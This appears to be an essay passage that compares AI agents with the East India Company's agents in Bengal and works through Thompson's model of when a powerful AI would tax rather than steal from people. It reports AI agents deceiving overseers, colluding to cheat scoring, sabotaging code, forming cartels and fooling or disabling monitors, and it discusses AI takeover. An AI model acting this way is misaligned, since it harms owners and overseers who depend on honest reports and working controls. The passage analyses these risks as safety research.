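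Owners can use other software to read an AI system's reasoning. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, found that the most advanced models reasoned in ordinary language when a task was hard, so this kind of monitoring will probably work. The monitoring systems that companies use caught many instances of harmful behaviour, but they varied in quality, and an agent could disable or fool some of them (METR 2026).

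METR also found that agents routinely deceived people or overstepped their authority to finish hard tasks, or to appear to have finished them. In July, a large number of OpenAI's agents went well beyond their assigned task and worked together for days to cheat the scoring (Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). In other case studies, models acting as agents sabotaged code and assisted fraud (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026, *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*). But METR knew of no agent that, outside artificial scenarios, had taken egregious steps to gain long-term power.

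So far, these agents resemble Charles Napier, who went beyond what London wanted in order to win in Sind, more than Paul Benfield, who lent money to the Nawab of Arcot for his own profit. This is not very reassuring, because the Company kept Sind after Napier conquered it.

The directors and ministers often accepted conquests that made them richer, and the owner of an AI system could face the same temptation. In Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Opus 4.8 formed fewer cartels and performed worse than the Claude models before it. An owner who looked only at the bank balance would have preferred the older models. GPT-5.5 won honestly, which suggests that good behaviour need not cost money, but owners will not always have a model that is both honest and the best at the job.

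### What economists know about bad agents

Economists have studied the principal-agent problem for decades, and some think their work should calm fears about AI. They measure the damage by "agency rents", the extra gains an agent makes because his principal cannot see everything he does. These rents are usually modest, even in models that assume a perfectly rational agent, and the research has not found that cleverer agents are worse for their principals. A child king, for example, would probably be better off with able ministers than with stupid ones. If AI agents are like other agents, people can deal with most of the problems as they appear.

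This argument depends heavily on the models' assumptions. Nearly all of them assume that the principal knows every action the agent could take and can enforce the contract. Very few include a principal who reasons less well than the agent. Small changes in the set-up can also change the results a great deal, so a finding about salesmen on commission may not apply to anything else.

The directors' experience in Bengal contradicts the first two assumptions. They had rules about private trade, but they did not anticipate in any contract that an employee might help to replace a nawab. The threat of dismissal was also small compared with the presents he could receive for doing so. An economic model in which the principal overlooks a disastrous action would not help anyone judge how likely the disaster was, because it would follow directly from that assumption.

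Measuring agency rents also leaves out what the agent does with the money. Clive's presents came mostly from Mir Jafar and cost the Company little at first, but he then used his fortune to influence the Company's elections. If AI agents could build up wealth from many small gains, how they later used it might matter much more than the gains themselves.

Competition could make the problem worse. The child king may have to trust his ministers if a neighbouring king has hired cleverer ones. Rival claimants in the Carnatic accepted European troops for much the same reason. A principal can normally dismiss an agent who breaks his promises, but by 1801 the Nawab of Awadh could no longer do without the Company's soldiers.

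The theory therefore settles very little about advanced AI either way. It makes it plausible that AI agents will take some gains at their owners' expense, but it doesn't show how large those gains would be.

A related hope is that powerful AIs would need property law among themselves and would respect human property under the same law. People could then live comfortably on their savings, even if they had nothing useful left to sell. The nawabs of Bengal were in roughly this position after 1765, with an income fixed by treaty. The Company cut that income twice within five years, while still enforcing contracts in its own courts.

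### Speed, state support and labour

The British state backed the Company. Royal Navy ships destroyed the French fort at Chandernagore, and royal regiments fought in many of the Company's later wars. An AI system acting against its owners would have no such help unless a government supported it. But Parliament could also end the Company's rule by statute, and a statute would not stop an AI system that did not obey the law.

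The Company also took almost a century to get from Plassey to the annexation of Awadh, which gave Indian rulers time to copy its drill and cannon. AI could move faster, because a trained model can be copied in far less time than it takes to train an officer, and the copies can work day and night. If a conquest by AI depended on better methods or weapons, the other side might have no time to copy them.

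The most important difference is probably labour. The Company always needed Indian soldiers, clerks, bankers, weavers and cultivators. Today's AI systems also depend on people to build and power their computers and to do most physical work, and the systems still have trouble with some office work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met its standard for an employee.

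If machines could do all of this work, people could no longer resist by refusing to do it, as the Company's Indian soldiers, the sepoys, did when they mutinied in 1857. An AI system with its own robots and power stations would not depend on human soldiers or workers.

### Would a powerful AI take everything?

In *Some economics of artificial super intelligence* (2025), the economist Henry Thompson argues that even a very powerful AI with no concern for people would often have good reason to leave them something. His example is an AI that wants to make paperclips and needs zinc, which people own. It can buy the zinc or steal it.

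Thompson first considers an AI that governments can still punish. It will trade rather than steal as long as people would rather go to the trouble of punishing a theft than put up with it. He then supposes the AI is too strong to punish but has equally strong rivals. People can move their production to whichever AI takes least, so each AI limits what it takes in order to keep them.

Next he removes the rivals. The AI can seize everything now and get little afterwards, because people stop producing much, or it can take a moderate tax every year. Call the first year's loot S, the small amount it can steal in each later year s, and the yearly tax T. The AI's patience is δ, the value it puts today on one unit of zinc next year. Taxing for ever is worth T/(1 − δ), and stealing is worth S + δs/(1 − δ). The AI therefore prefers to tax if

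δ(S − s) ≥ S − T.

Suppose an AI system can either steal 100 units now and 20 in each later year, or tax 60 every year. It will tax if its discount factor δ, the value it places on a unit received next year relative to one received now, is at least 0.5. If δ is 0.9, taxing is worth 600 units and stealing 280. If δ is 0.3, taxing is worth about 86 and stealing about 109. Thompson expects a superintelligent AI to be patient, since it can make backups of itself and has no natural lifespan. It might even limit its own power, for example by committing to a fixed tax, so that people would feel safe producing more.

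In Thompson's bleakest case, the AI meets people only once and has no stake in their future. People can protect themselves by producing only what they need to live on, which leaves very little to steal. If the AI wants more, it has to pay in advance. He concludes that the worst outcome can happen only if nobody can punish the AI, nobody can leave, and the AI is impatient.

### Thompson's model in Bengal

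The model explains the Company's early behaviour quite well. The Mughals could punish the Company, as they did when it attacked them in the 1680s, and for decades afterwards it mostly traded. Once it had beaten every army near Bengal, it began to take wealth by force.

From 1765 the Company had reason to act like Thompson's patient tax collector, because it had no serious rival in the province and the emperor had granted it the revenue permanently. Yet it kept up the land tax through the famine of 1769–70, partly because the people who set and collected the tax did not expect to stay long. A tax collector with a one-year lease and a one-in-four chance of renewal has a δ of at most 0.25, so with the numbers above he would strip the land, however patient the shareholders were.

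AI systems may have the same problem. A model could last forever, but developers replace their models often. Vending-Bench 2 scores an agent only on its bank balance at the end of the year, so the agent has no reason to consider the customers it would have the following year. Thompson's result therefore depends less on how long an AI could exist than on how far into the future its goal extends.

Leaving did not protect people in Bengal either. In Thompson's model, the ruler loses income as soon as people leave, but the Company delayed most of its loss through najay, a charge on the neighbours of those who fled.

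Thompson's prediction about self-restraint did come true, but only after 28 years, when the Permanent Settlement fixed Bengal's land tax permanently. The settlement protected landholders but not the cultivators who paid them rent. An AI might likewise make firm promises only to the people whose cooperation it most needed. Under Thompson's assumptions, nobody could enforce those promises, so they would last only as long as the AI valued the future income.

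Payment in advance gave Bengal's producers little protection. The Company paid weavers in advance, but with taxes collected from other people in Bengal. Cultivators could not easily fall back on growing only their own food, because they owed tax whether or not they had grown anything to sell. Thompson's bargain works only if people can survive without dealing with the AI and the AI must pay with something of its own.

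His standard for avoiding catastrophe is also low. He accepts that a patient AI might keep people as slaves and avoid only the harm that would reduce their output. The Company never took everything either, yet probably more than a million people died in the famine.

The Company at least needed the survivors, since land was worth little to it without people to farm it. Thompson thinks an AI would need people too, because even if it could produce zinc more cheaply than they could, it would have better uses for its time. That gives it a reason to buy zinc from them, but it may not give it a reason to leave them the land and energy they live on if it could produce more with those itself.
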